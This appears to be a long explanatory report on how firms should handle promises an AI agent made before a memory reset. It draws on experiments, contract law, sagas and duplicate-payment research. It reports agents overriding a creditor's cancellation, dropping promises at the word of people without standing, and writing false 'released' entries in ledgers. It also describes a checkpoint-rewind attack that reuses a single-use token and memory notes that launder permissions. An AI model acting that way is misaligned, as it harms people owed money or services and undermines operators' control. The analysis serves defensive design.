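|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8 → 6 | 67 → 62 | 9 → 7 | 94 → 89 | 7 → 49 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 → 6 | 53 → 43 | 11 → −1 | 100 → 94 | 10 → 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 → 67 | 32 → 25 | −3 → −11 | 67 → 44 | 8 → 57 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31 → 25 | 4 → 8 | 33 → −4 | 72 → 11 | 32 → 81 |
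| GPT-6 Luna | 36 → 28 | 21 → 49 | 22 → −3 | 72 → 44 | 1 → 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 11 → −16 | 8 → 0 | 44 → 100 |

(GPT-6 Luna is an OpenAI model and has nothing to do with Luna, the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco.)

Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma mostly made the override error. Qwen3.5 9B would acknowledge the creditor's cancellation, promise not to act, then act anyway when the condition came true a few turns later. It seems to have lost track of the cancellation. Gemma sometimes asked the creditor, was told the task was cancelled, and did it anyway.

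Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely or never did this, but without the rule they usually dropped a promise when someone directly asked them to. When a colleague with no standing said "don't do it", Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the manager said it, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs, respectively. Llama's results are weak evidence about obedience, because it dropped most promises whether or not anyone cancelled them.

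When there was no rule, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol usually accepted a bystander colleague's "go ahead after all", even though the creditor had cancelled the promise. In many runs, the model acted immediately instead of waiting for the promise's original condition to be met. Qwen3.5 9B did so in 83% of its runs.

Without the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the creditor in 89% of runs when a colleague gave a second-hand report of the cancellation, and in none when the manager did. But with the six models pooled, rank mattered less than standing. Wei and colleagues' statistical model implies that standing multiplied the odds of a dropped promise by about 5.8, and outranking the creditor by about 1.6.

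One of the six tasks asked the assistant to post an announcement but didn't supply the text, so some models asked for it and never posted anything. This faulty task accounted for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's apparent forgetting. Excluding it raises the model's net rate of unauthorised release with no rule from 11% to 27%. The chats are artificial, and nobody but the creditor ever answers the agent's questions, so the percentages aren't estimates of rates in real offices. The contrast between the two errors is much larger than these problems could explain.

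### Why a rule doesn't stop override

In most models, the operator's rule reduced unauthorised release to roughly the level of forgetting. It did little to reduce override, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate more than doubled. To find out why, Wei and colleagues removed the rule and supplied pieces of information one at a time.

The first change was to add a short statement of principle, saying that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only that person or a deputy can release it. Unauthorised release (before subtracting forgetting) fell from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Override barely changed in the small models.

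The researchers then showed the agent an accurate note of the open commitment, its creditor and any deputy. This cut unauthorised release further, to 10% for Qwen3.8 27B and zero for GPT-6.1 Sol. But override rose in three models, for instance from 53% to 74% in Gemma. The note still listed a booking as owed to Alice after she had cancelled it, and the models relied on the note.

Finally, they added a status line recording any valid release. Override fell from 74% to 32% in Gemma, from 63% to 24% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 37% to 3% in GPT-6 Luna, but Llama did not improve.

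An agent that knows only the rule about who may release a commitment can tell that Alice may cancel and her manager may not, but it may have forgotten that Alice did cancel. An agent that has only a record of releases knows that the promise has ended, but the record gives it no reason to refuse the next unauthorised request. Letting the smaller models reason before answering had a similarly one-sided effect. It cut Gemma's override rate from 53% to 9%, but without a rule, Gemma's net rate of unauthorised release rose from 11% to 46%.

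Leaving the status line out of a record is a realistic mistake. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what agent-memory products do when an organisation revokes a policy and replaces it. Zep CE returned the revoked policy by default, with nothing to show the caller that it had been revoked. Langmem and cognee did not keep the revoked policy, which avoids that error but would leave a fresh instance unable to tell a cancelled promise from one that was never made.

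### When the agent keeps its own ledger

In these tests the researchers supplied the notes, which were always correct, but a working agent would have to write its own. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a commitment ledger, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had no override to fix. The agent could use one tool to add a promise and its creditor, and another to mark the promise open, released, done or on hold. It could also note who had caused the change. The software showed the agent the ledger after every message.

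| Model | Override, no ledger → ledger | Unauthorised release (net), no ledger → ledger | Wrong releases in the ledger, no rule → rule | Fully correct runs with the rule, no ledger → ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67 → 6 | 9 → 67 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 → 4 | 11 → 55 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 24 | −3 → 16 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 → 0 | 33 → 48 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 73 |
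| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 22 → 31 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 83 |

In runs without the rule (the first two columns of results), the ledger almost eliminated override in every model but Llama. But it made unauthorised release worse in all five models, and far worse in Gemma and Qwen3.5 9B. When a colleague who had no standing to release the commitment said "don't bother", the models wrote "released" in the ledger and then acted on that entry.

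Every model did better with both the rule and the ledger than with the rule alone, although only GPT-6 Luna's improvement was clearly larger than chance variation. An operator therefore shouldn't add a ledger without also telling the agent who may release which commitments.

The test was also easier than real use because the researchers entered the original promise in the ledger themselves, so the models only had to update it. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that agents often don't make the tool call that would save something, and the ledger is no use for a promise that was never entered.

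Keeping a list also doesn't guarantee that an agent acts on it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models over a simulated week on 81 deferred tasks, some of which changed during the week. A to-do ledger reduced wrongly timed or unnecessary actions from 199 to 134 across the eight models, but the overall score rose only from 60.0% to 62.8%. With the ledger, the models did slightly worse on tasks that carried over to a later day, by about four tasks in 56. With every method tested, the models got no more than half of those tasks right, and no more than half of the tasks that someone had changed.

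When a ledger survives a reset, one agent has written it and a different one reads it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) did, using notes that recorded permissions rather than promises. One model took notes on who had approved what, and another saw only the notes and decided whether to make a purchase, a trade or a system change. When the notes wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, it did so once in 390 trials. Using a different model to read the notes made almost no difference. An old ledger that wrongly marks a commitment as released would probably mislead a fresh instance just as reliably.

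Most of the errors came from updating the notes incrementally. The second model carried out 27.7% of the requests it should have refused when it relied on structured notes that a model had updated as it went along, and 0.8% when the note-taker had read the whole history at once. After a reset, a firm that still has its mail may do better to rebuild the ledger from it than to trust the old ledger.

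The note-taker was instructed to record only what an authorised approver had granted. This helped in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem in cybersecurity was that updates failed to save, and the instruction made this more common. Operators should check that the ledger changes when an authorised person releases a promise.

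### "The customer cancelled that"

Suppose the firm's warehouse manager sends the fresh instance this message on Thursday, the day before the refund is due. Wei and colleagues didn't reset their agents, so what follows is an inference from their results.

GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out a promise that its creditor had released, but it still had the creditor's message in its context. A fresh instance of the same model wouldn't have that message. If it found the emailed promise but missed the customer's later reply, it could easily pay a refund the customer had declined. The rule about who may release a promise is less likely to be lost, because operators usually put such rules in the agent's standing instructions, which a memory reset doesn't erase. The instance most needs to recover the record of what has happened to each promise.

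The manager's message is second-hand evidence that the customer released the firm, but it isn't itself a release. The instance first has to know what "that" refers to. The firm may owe nothing if the customer cancelled the refund, but it may have even more reason to pay if the customer cancelled the order the refund was for. The instance also needs to know who is owed the money, whether the customer named anyone to decide for them, and whether the firm has already paid or agreed to something else, such as a store credit.

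The instance should ask the manager which customer and promise the message is about, and how the customer cancelled. If the manager can forward an email in which the customer declines the refund, that email is the customer's own release and the matter is probably settled. A phone call that nobody wrote down is weaker evidence, so the instance should ask the customer a neutral question, such as "We promised you a refund by Friday. Do you still want it?" If the message instead says "we understand you no longer need your refund", a busy customer might lose the money by not replying.

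While it waits, the instance should record that the manager has reported a cancellation and the customer hasn't confirmed it. It shouldn't write "released", since the next instance would probably take that as settled. If the manager writes again to say "pay it after all", that message has no more authority than the first. If the customer hasn't answered by Friday and there is no email showing that they cancelled, the firm should treat the refund as still due.

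## Honouring, renegotiating or withdrawing a commitment after a reset

Once the firm knows what its agent promised, and that nobody with standing has released the firm from that promise, it can honour the commitment, renegotiate it with the counterparty, or withdraw. Withdrawing means telling the counterparty that the firm won't perform and paying for the loss this causes.

### Six questions

A firm that has just found an old promise in its sent mail can work through these questions:

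1. Is it binding? If there is a contract, or the firm has some other duty to perform, it should plan to honour the commitment unless a later answer rules that out.
2. Has the other side relied on it? A counterparty who has spent money or turned down other work may have a claim even without a contract. If there is no duty and no reliance, the firm can withdraw with a polite message.
3. Is it lawful? The firm must not carry out an illegal deal, however much the other side was counting on it.
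4. Can the firm still perform? If the stock is gone or the date has passed, the firm will have to offer a substitute or money.
5. Would performing defeat the purpose of the reset? If so, the firm should look for another way to perform before it withdraws.
6. What would making good cost, compared with performing?

Legality comes third, although it can overrule the first two answers, because a firm that can't lawfully keep a commitment still needs to know who has lost money by relying on it. Cost comes last because hardly anyone sues over a $40 refund, so a firm that starts with cost will tend to break its smallest promises.

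The question about the reset's purpose is the easiest to abuse, since a firm that regrets its old deals could blame any of them on the memory it deleted. A narrower test is whether keeping the promise would bring back what the firm removed. Suppose the firm reset its agent because an attacker had planted false bank details for the supplier. The order still stands, and the firm can pay the supplier's real account. If the reset followed a privacy request, and the freelancer's weekly report draws on the records the firm had to delete, the report has to change or stop. An order that merely looks too large in hindsight is no problem under this test, because taking delivery doesn't restore any bad memory. (Arrangements that go on serving the old agent's aims are harder.)

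To apply the test after an attack, the firm has to know which deals resulted from the planted entries. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the internal state that authorised them, and the firm would need that link here. If the reset destroyed it, someone will have to judge each deal by its terms.

The questions sort the purchasing agent's four commitments like this:

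| Commitment | Binding? | Reliance | Obstacles | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Perhaps not, if it was pure goodwill | The customer may have bought a replacement | None, since a person can pay it | Honour |
| 400 custom units | Yes | The supplier has bought material and started work | None | Depends on what the units are worth to the firm |
| 12% discount | Yes for orders already placed, and perhaps for longer | The buyer may have printed a price list | None | Honour the binding part, perhaps renegotiate the rest |
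| Weekly report | Yes, until a notice period ends | The freelancer may have turned down other work | Only if it needs deleted data | Pay for delivered reports, then continue or give notice |

A promised refund is an easy case because refusing to pay a debt rarely saves money. If the customer has a right to the refund, the damages for not paying it are the refund itself plus the cost of the dispute.

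Honouring the discount in full would cost the firm $6,000 on the buyer's planned $50,000 of orders. Suppose the discount is an offer that an American firm must keep open for only three months, after which the firm cuts it to the 5% it had originally allowed. If the buyer orders evenly through the year, the firm gives up $1,500 in the first three months and $1,875 in the other nine. If it also pays for the buyer's $900 price list, the total is $4,275. Cutting the discount therefore saves $1,725 but annoys a customer with $50,000 of planned orders, so the firm may well decide to honour it in full.

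### The 400 units in numbers

The firm pays $8,000 if it takes the units. They cost the supplier $6,000 in total to make, which leaves a profit of $2,000. When the firm finds the order, the supplier has spent $2,500 and has $3,500 left to spend. Nobody else will buy the units.

If the firm withdraws, the supplier can claim expectation damages, which aim to put it where it would have been had the firm performed. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, has two formulas. The ordinary one, in the New York State Senate's *Seller's Damages for Non-acceptance or Repudiation*, is the contract price minus the goods' market price and the expenses the seller saves. If that doesn't fully compensate the seller, the second formula, in the text published by the Maine Legislature, is the seller's lost profit plus its reasonably incurred costs, minus any resale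 proceeds.

Here the second formula gives $2,000 + $2,500 − $0 = $4,500. The ordinary formula gives the same result if the market price of unsaleable goods is zero, since $8,000 − $0 − $3,500 = $4,500.

What the firm should do depends on how much the units are worth to it:

| | Worth $5,000 to the firm | Worth $2,000 to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Perform (value of the units less $8,000) | −$3,000 | −$6,000 |
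| Withdraw (pay damages) | −$4,500 | −$4,500 |
| Cheaper choice | Perform, by $1,500 | Withdraw, by $1,500 |

If the units are worth V to the firm, performing leaves it with V − $8,000 and withdrawing leaves it with −$4,500. The two are equal when V = $3,500, so the firm should take the units if they are worth more than that to it and withdraw if they are worth less.

The $3,500 matches what the supplier has left to spend because the supplier makes its $2,000 profit either way, so the firm bears the whole effect of the decision. Finishing the units uses another $3,500 of labour and material, which is worthwhile only if the finished units are worth more than $3,500 to somebody. The money already spent doesn't count, because neither choice gets it back.

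It follows that the threshold moves as the supplier works:

| Supplier has spent | Damages if the firm withdraws | Firm should perform if the units are worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,500 | $4,500 | $3,500 |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| $6,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

A firm that values the units at $2,000 would lose $2,000 if it found the order and withdrew on the first day, and loses $4,500 if it does so now. Once the supplier has spent more than $4,000, withdrawing costs the firm more than the $6,000 it would lose by taking delivery. Most of the cost of a forgotten order therefore comes from the delay in noticing it. After the firm withdraws, the supplier generally has to act reasonably, which here would mean stopping work instead of finishing the units.

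Renegotiation can work when the firm would pay more to avoid taking the units than the $4,500 a court would award the supplier. If the units are worth $2,000 to the firm, it would pay up to $6,000 to avoid taking them, and the supplier should accept anything above $4,500. At $5,000, for example, the supplier gets $500 more than a court would award, without having to sue, and the firm loses $1,000 less than it would by taking delivery. If the units are worth $5,000 to the firm, no price suits both, because the firm would pay at most $3,000 and the supplier would want at least $4,500.

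### What the sum leaves out

Only the supplier knows that it has spent $2,500. A firm that has wiped its agent's notes would struggle to challenge a claim for $4,000, so it should ask for invoices before deciding. Legal fees could easily exceed the $1,500 difference between the two choices.

The loss of trust is harder to value in dollars. A supplier that has had one order cancelled may ask for payment in advance next time, and so may other suppliers who hear about it. If the firm expects to order from this supplier for years, it could reasonably accept units worth only $2,000 to it and write off the difference. The firm can also avoid Owens's objection to buying its way out of a promise by offering the $5,000 and asking the supplier to release it from the order.

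Comparing costs doesn't work when the loss isn't mainly financial. Laura Mack lost her home after her landlord disowned an email its AI agent had sent. If a clinic's agent has booked a patient a $60 ride to dialysis, the fare doesn't measure the harm of missing the session. Contract damages often exclude distress and may come months later. In cases like these, an operator should keep the promise if it lawfully can and argue about the cost afterwards.

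### Compensation and sagas

Refunds, cancellation payments and apologies make up for things the firm can't undo. Database engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction and reverses them all if any of them fails. To do this safely, it restricts other users' access to the affected data until the transaction finishes, so one that runs for hours holds up anyone else who needs that data.

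In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones and letting other work run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did. Other users may already have seen and acted on those steps, much as a supplier may have acted on an agent's order, so the system has to correct them with a new transaction.

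*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to groups of language-model agents. Each step Tⱼ has a compensating step Cⱼ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁ and works backwards to C₁. The paper's example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. It then replans the affected part of the trip.

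Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation doesn't necessarily restore the starting point. Chang and Geng describe the result of compensation as a return to the original state, which is less accurate, because their own flight step allows for cancellation fees that the traveller doesn't get back. After the firm pays the supplier $4,500, it has less money and the material is still cut.

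Compensation also depends on records that a reset can delete. To cancel a hotel booking, an agent needs the confirmation number, the cancellation deadline and a note of what else depends on the booking. Chang and Geng keep these outside the agents' contexts so that the system can compensate even if the original agent is no longer available. That would help after a reset if the operator didn't also wipe the outside store, but they didn't test this. In their March 2025 experiments, they gave four planning problems to models that are now far out of date. In one, a delayed flight disrupted a family's Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended.

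Cancelling in reverse order can go wrong when the other party has to agree. Suppose the agent ordered the 400 units, then rented a storage room, then booked a van to collect them. A saga would cancel the van, then the storage room, then the order. But if the supplier refuses to cancel, the firm has 400 units arriving and nowhere to put them. Unlike a database, which can reliably run its own compensating steps, the firm needs the supplier's agreement, so it should settle with the supplier before it cancels the van and the storage room.

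### Paying twice

A firm trying to honour its agent's promises can also carry out the same promise twice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, studied how this happens when software restores an agent from a saved checkpoint. In their example, an agent creates a reference number, sends Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls for a receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to the moment before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. Because the reference numbers differ, the bank treats these as separate payments and makes both, so Bob receives $1,000.

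Banks and payment companies guard against accidental repeats by ignoring a second request with the same reference. This works for conventional programs, which resend the old reference, but not for an agent that makes up a new one. In Zheng and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank, the agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. Ten trials of one model are too few to establish a general rate, but user reports suggest that the problem is common. The researchers surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured an outside action happened only once. Users had reported repeated emails in one and repeated card charges in another.

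Restoring an agent can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the point where it still holds the token and tells it to delete someone else's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

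Zheng and colleagues propose software that records every irreversible action outside the agent. If a restored agent repeats a request, the software returns the old result without repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, such as in who gets the money, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. They had not built the software when they published, and they note that the language model comparing the requests could misjudge them. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents the same type of remedy, called REMIT, and describes another system, Crab, that gives a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat finished actions.

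A full memory reset causes duplicates in a different way. The restored agent in these tests was still in the middle of paying. A fresh instance has no payment in progress, but it may find the email promising a refund and miss the bank entry showing that the old instance paid it. The instance should check the account it would pay from, or ask the supplier whether an order already exists, before it performs any commitment it has recovered. The firm can also generate the reference number from the commitment, such as the customer's order number followed by "refund", instead of letting the model choose it. Two instances would then send the same reference. Payment services may remember references for only a short time, so the firm still has to check the account.

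An agent can lose track of its purchases without a reset or a restore. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026), Andon Labs attributes the ordering problems at its AI-run café in Stockholm to the agent's limited context window. The agent forgets old orders once they drop out of the window. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. But forgetting probably doesn't explain all the bad orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the agent buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones kept spoiling. A perfect record of past orders wouldn't have prevented those bad decisions.

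### What a bankruptcy trustee does with old contracts

Bankruptcy trustees regularly take over contracts they had no part in making, so their rules are a natural model for a firm in this position. In the US, govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* lets the trustee who manages a bankrupt company's affairs assume or reject an executory contract, meaning one that both sides still have to perform in part, with the court's approval. To assume a contract that the company has already broken, the trustee must fix the breach and compensate the other side for its financial loss, or give adequate assurance of doing both promptly. The trustee must also give adequate assurance of future performance.

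When a bankrupt company rejects a contract, the rejection counts as a breach. In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), a bankrupt clothing maker argued that rejecting its contract with a distributor also ended the distributor's right to use its trademarks. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a breach doesn't take back rights that a contract has already granted. It compared the clothing maker to a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and then stops servicing it. The dealer can't take the copier back. The law firm can either keep it, go on paying and sue over the servicing, or return it and sue.

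An operator whose agent has been reset could borrow several of these bankruptcy rules. It can keep or reject each inherited contract as a whole. If it keeps one, it can pay any late invoices and confirm in writing that it will perform. If it withdraws from the 12% discount, it shouldn't bill the buyer for the discount on goods already sold. In some bankruptcies, the other party can ask the court to set a date by which the trustee must choose. The operator should accept a deadline too, because a supplier with half-cut material also needs an answer.

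The operator shouldn't copy bankruptcy's discount on damages. A bankrupt company can't pay everyone, so a party whose contract the trustee rejects usually joins the other unsecured creditors, who may get only cents on the dollar. At ten cents on the dollar, withdrawing from the order would cost $450 instead of $4,500, and the purchasing firm would save money by rejecting the units unless they were worth more than $7,550. But the firm is solvent and can pay the full $4,500, so it has no justification for shifting any of that loss to the supplier.

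The operator also chose to reset the agent. If a reset let the operator shed contracts cheaply, it would have a reason to reset whenever prices moved against it. In a bankruptcy, a court notifies creditors and has to approve each rejection of a contract, though it generally defers to the trustee's business judgement. Nobody supervises an operator that wipes its agent, and the supplier may not know there is a decision to challenge.

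### Honoured deals and abandoned ones

In two Anthropic experiments, people dealt with agreements that agents had made, though neither experiment tested a reset. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got a $100 budget and a Claude agent that bought and sold belongings for them in a week-long office marketplace. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

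Anthropic had promised at the outset that the exchange would really happen, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether to honour what the agents had agreed. One employee ended up buying a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee's agent had offered a free day with her dog, and the two people went through with it, though a court would probably have called the promise gratuitous.

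The marketplace ran in four parallel versions, and only one was real. Participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in the other three made deals in much the same words, but those deals bound nobody, because everyone knew beforehand that only one run would count. A clear rule set in advance can therefore determine whether an agent's agreement is a commitment. The experiment is weak evidence about how people behave when honouring a deal is expensive, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and the median price across the four runs was $12.

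Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase of an experiment with an AI-run office shop, describes two deals that people stopped. In one, an engineer asked the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as chief executive, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price in cash. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

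Claudius also tried to recruit an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour to deal with shoplifting. It dropped the offer after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the rate was well below California's minimum wage.

Under the six questions, both withdrawals were right because the plans were unlawful, and they harmed nobody because nobody had relied on the plans. The wage offer would have been harder to withdraw a week later. If the employee had already worked ten hours, the shop would have owed at least the minimum wage for those hours, even though the offered rate was illegal.

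In both cases a person spotted a problem that the agents had missed. Seymour Cash was supposed to impose discipline on Claudius, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A fresh instance reviewing earlier commitments would usually run on the same model as its predecessor too. The shop's models are old, but the operator should still have a person, or at least a different model, review the large commitments.

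### Terms to agree before a reset

An operator can make commitments easier to handle after a reset by limiting what its agent agrees to. The simplest limit is an expiry date. If the agent had offered the 12% discount for 30 days, the firm would have risked about $500 instead of $6,000. If every offer lapses after 30 days, the firm can also stop its agent making new ones, wait a month and then reset it, knowing that no offers are still open. This works for a routine software change, but not when an attacker is in the system and the firm can't wait. Expiry dates suit offers better than debts, since a customer who is owed a refund shouldn't lose it because the firm was slow to pay.

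A spending limit has to cover what the agent may agree to as well as what it may pay, because a $5,000 cap on its company card wouldn't have stopped it ordering $8,000 of units on credit. The supplier also has to know about the limit. The running total must be kept somewhere the reset won't erase, just as the server kept its own list of used tokens. If the agent has spent $8,000 of a $10,000 monthly budget and the only count is in its memory, it could spend another $10,000 after a reset.

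Payment records can help settle what the parties agreed. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, in a dispute, what information each participant saw. Such a record would survive a reset if the payment companies hold a copy, but the firm whose agent made the deal would still have to decide whether to honour it.

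A contract can also deal with resets directly. For the 400 units, a useful clause might read:

> If we reset or replace our purchasing agent, this order remains in force. A named member of staff will confirm it within five working days. Until then, you may pause work, and we will extend the delivery date to match.

This gives the supplier a person to contact and stops its costs from rising while the firm catches up. A clause under which every order lapses on a reset would instead let the firm cancel at will by wiping its agent, and careful suppliers would charge more or refuse. It could also leave the firm unable to hold the supplier to the order, because common-law courts may treat a promise that one side can drop whenever it likes as no promise at all. American bankruptcy law already restricts a related kind of clause. With some exceptions, section 365 overrides clauses that end a contract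 just because one party has become insolvent.

The parties could instead set a cancellation price. Suppose the order lets the firm cancel by paying the supplier's costs so far plus 10%. Once the supplier has spent $2,500, cancelling costs $2,750, and the firm will cancel unless the units are worth more than $5,250 to it. If they are worth $5,000, it cancels, even though finishing them would have cost only another $3,500. A price equal to costs so far plus the supplier's full $2,000 profit avoids that waste by bringing the threshold back to $3,500.

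## Finding the counterparties and telling them

The purchasing firm knows its agent bought things and answered mail, but nobody there knows what the agent told people. Before the firm can decide what to do about a promise, it has to find the promise, check it and contact the person relying on it.

### Taking the inventory

An agent can make promises only through channels it can write to, so the firm's search starts with a list of the agent's accounts, passwords and phone numbers.

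| Source | What the firm can find there | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | The refund, the discount, the emailed order | Anything the agent agreed on somebody else's website |
| Bank and card records | Deposits, repeat charges, promises the agent has already kept | Anything not yet due |
| Calendar and scheduler | Deadlines, callbacks, the weekly report | What the firm owes on the date |
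| Ticket queue | Work the agent passed to staff | Promises that never became tickets |
| Call logs | Whom the agent spoke to, and when | The content of the call, unless the firm recorded it |
| Counterparties' statements and order confirmations | What they think the firm owes | Anyone the firm doesn't think to ask |

Reading the mail is the biggest job. *Smart To-Do* (2020) describes a classifier that picks out sentences in which the sender of an email promises to do something. It found 84% of the promises in its test emails, and 86% of the sentences it flagged were promises. It would probably do worse on a real mailbox, where promises are likely to be rarer than in its labelled sentences, more than a quarter of which were promises. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 sentences in the firm's mailbox are promises. If the test had the same mix as the labelled sentences, a classifier with those error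 rates would find 252 promises, miss 48 and also flag about 530 ordinary sentences. Today's language models should do better, but someone still has to read the sentences they flag.

Tang and colleagues' detector for empty promises extracts more detail, including who has to act, what triggers the promise and when it falls due. It reads the agent's tool calls along with each reply, so the firm would want to run a similar detector before a reset deletes the tool-call log.

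The search also has to separate what the agent proposed from what both sides agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are bad at this. In its 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user accepts in one version and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user accepted the arrangement and ask the user if not. No combination of model and memory system got both versions right in more than 23% of pairs, and giving the models the whole conversation history didn't help much. One model's score rose from 7% to 41% when it was told whether the user had accepted. The models were mostly small, cheap ones, so frontier models may do better. Still, each entry in the firm's inventory should record who proposed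 the terms, who accepted them and which version they accepted.

Once the firm knows what it agreed to, software can work out much of what it still owes. *Tosca* (2017) uses a language called Cupid, in which a designer specifies which logged messages create and discharge a commitment. In its example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship goods. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant has five more to ship, and the software marks the commitment violated if the log shows no shipment by then. For the refund, the agent's email would create the commitment and a bank entry would discharge it. This works only if both records share a reference, such as an order number.

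Some commitments leave no record at the firm. The agent may have agreed to terms in an unrecorded phone call, clicked "accept" on a supplier's website, or used a sub-agent whose logs disappeared when its task ended. Auditors have a similar problem with debts that a company forgot to enter in its books. They write to regular suppliers, including some to whom the company appears to owe nothing, and they check later payments for bills that belong to the earlier period. An operator can likewise ask for statements from everyone the agent dealt with and, for a few months, treat each unexpected invoice or delivery as possible evidence of a promise.

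### Why the inventory comes before the wipe

The agent's memory is the best index to its promises. It may contain the only note of a phone call, or the reason for a puzzling email. The firm should stop the agent from sending anything, copy its memory and logs, list its promises, and only then reset it. If the agent keeps working during the search, the list will be out of date by the time it is finished.

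The firm can also ask the old agent for a list, but should use it only as a source of leads. Agents often recorded invalid releases in the ledgers that Wei and colleagues gave them, so the firm shouldn't drop a promise just because the agent has marked it as released.

An operator under attack can't wait for a full search of the agent's memory. It can cut off the agent's access, copy the memory to storage that no working agent reads, reset the agent, and then search the copy. The copy may contain the attacker's instructions, so a person should check the results and give the fresh instance only names, amounts, dates and other plain facts.

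Mail keeps arriving while the firm finds and notifies counterparties. A buyer may accept the agent's offer an hour after the firm switches the agent off, which creates a contract that is missing from the old agent's records. The inventory should therefore include open offers, and the mailbox should keep receiving mail.

### Keeping proof and deleting data

An inventory lists people by name and what the firm owes them, which is awkward if the firm reset the agent because of a privacy request. Ding and colleagues list five properties that an always-on agent's records should keep as they change. Two of these are that a deletion should reach every derived copy and that each record should stay linked to its source. They can conflict, because a firm that deletes the customer's email everywhere loses the source of the refund entry.

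Data-protection law allows for some of this. The right to erasure under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has exceptions for data that a business needs to meet a legal obligation, such as keeping accounts, or to bring or defend legal claims. California's privacy law lets the businesses it covers keep data they need to complete a transaction or perform a contract with the person.

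These exceptions cover only what the purpose requires. The firm could justify keeping "refund of $40 on order 1182, promised 2 March, due Friday", but would struggle to justify keeping the customer's explanation that she was in hospital when the parcel came, unless that was part of the dispute. The time limit for suing is a rough guide to how long to keep an entry. It is usually four years for sales of goods in the United States and six for ordinary contracts in England.

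The customer may also want the firm to keep the proof. Under the GDPR, someone who needs data for a legal claim can ask a business to restrict its use instead of erasing it. A customer who asks for erasure while waiting for a refund may not realise that it could remove the proof she is owed one, so the firm should pay her before erasing the data.

### Saving the record before saying "agreed"

An inventory repairs damage after the fact, and better software would make most of that work unnecessary. In the 1980s, engineers designing computer systems to survive crashes worked out that before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it sent the message from, whatever fails later. Meeting this requirement is known as the output-commit problem. The outside world here means anything that can't undo what a message made it do. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery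 Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't take back the money it has dispensed. The outside world may also be unable to repeat its own messages, so systems commonly save each incoming message before the program processes it.

A memory reset produces what this literature calls an inconsistent state, in which the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending. When both are programs, the fix is to roll back the receiver as well, but the firm can't do that to the supplier.

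The rule needs adapting for resets because crash recovery aims to restore the program's earlier state, while an operator that resets an agent wants that state gone. The operator should therefore save only the obligation, somewhere the reset won't clear. A notes file in the agent's own memory would survive a crash but not a reset.

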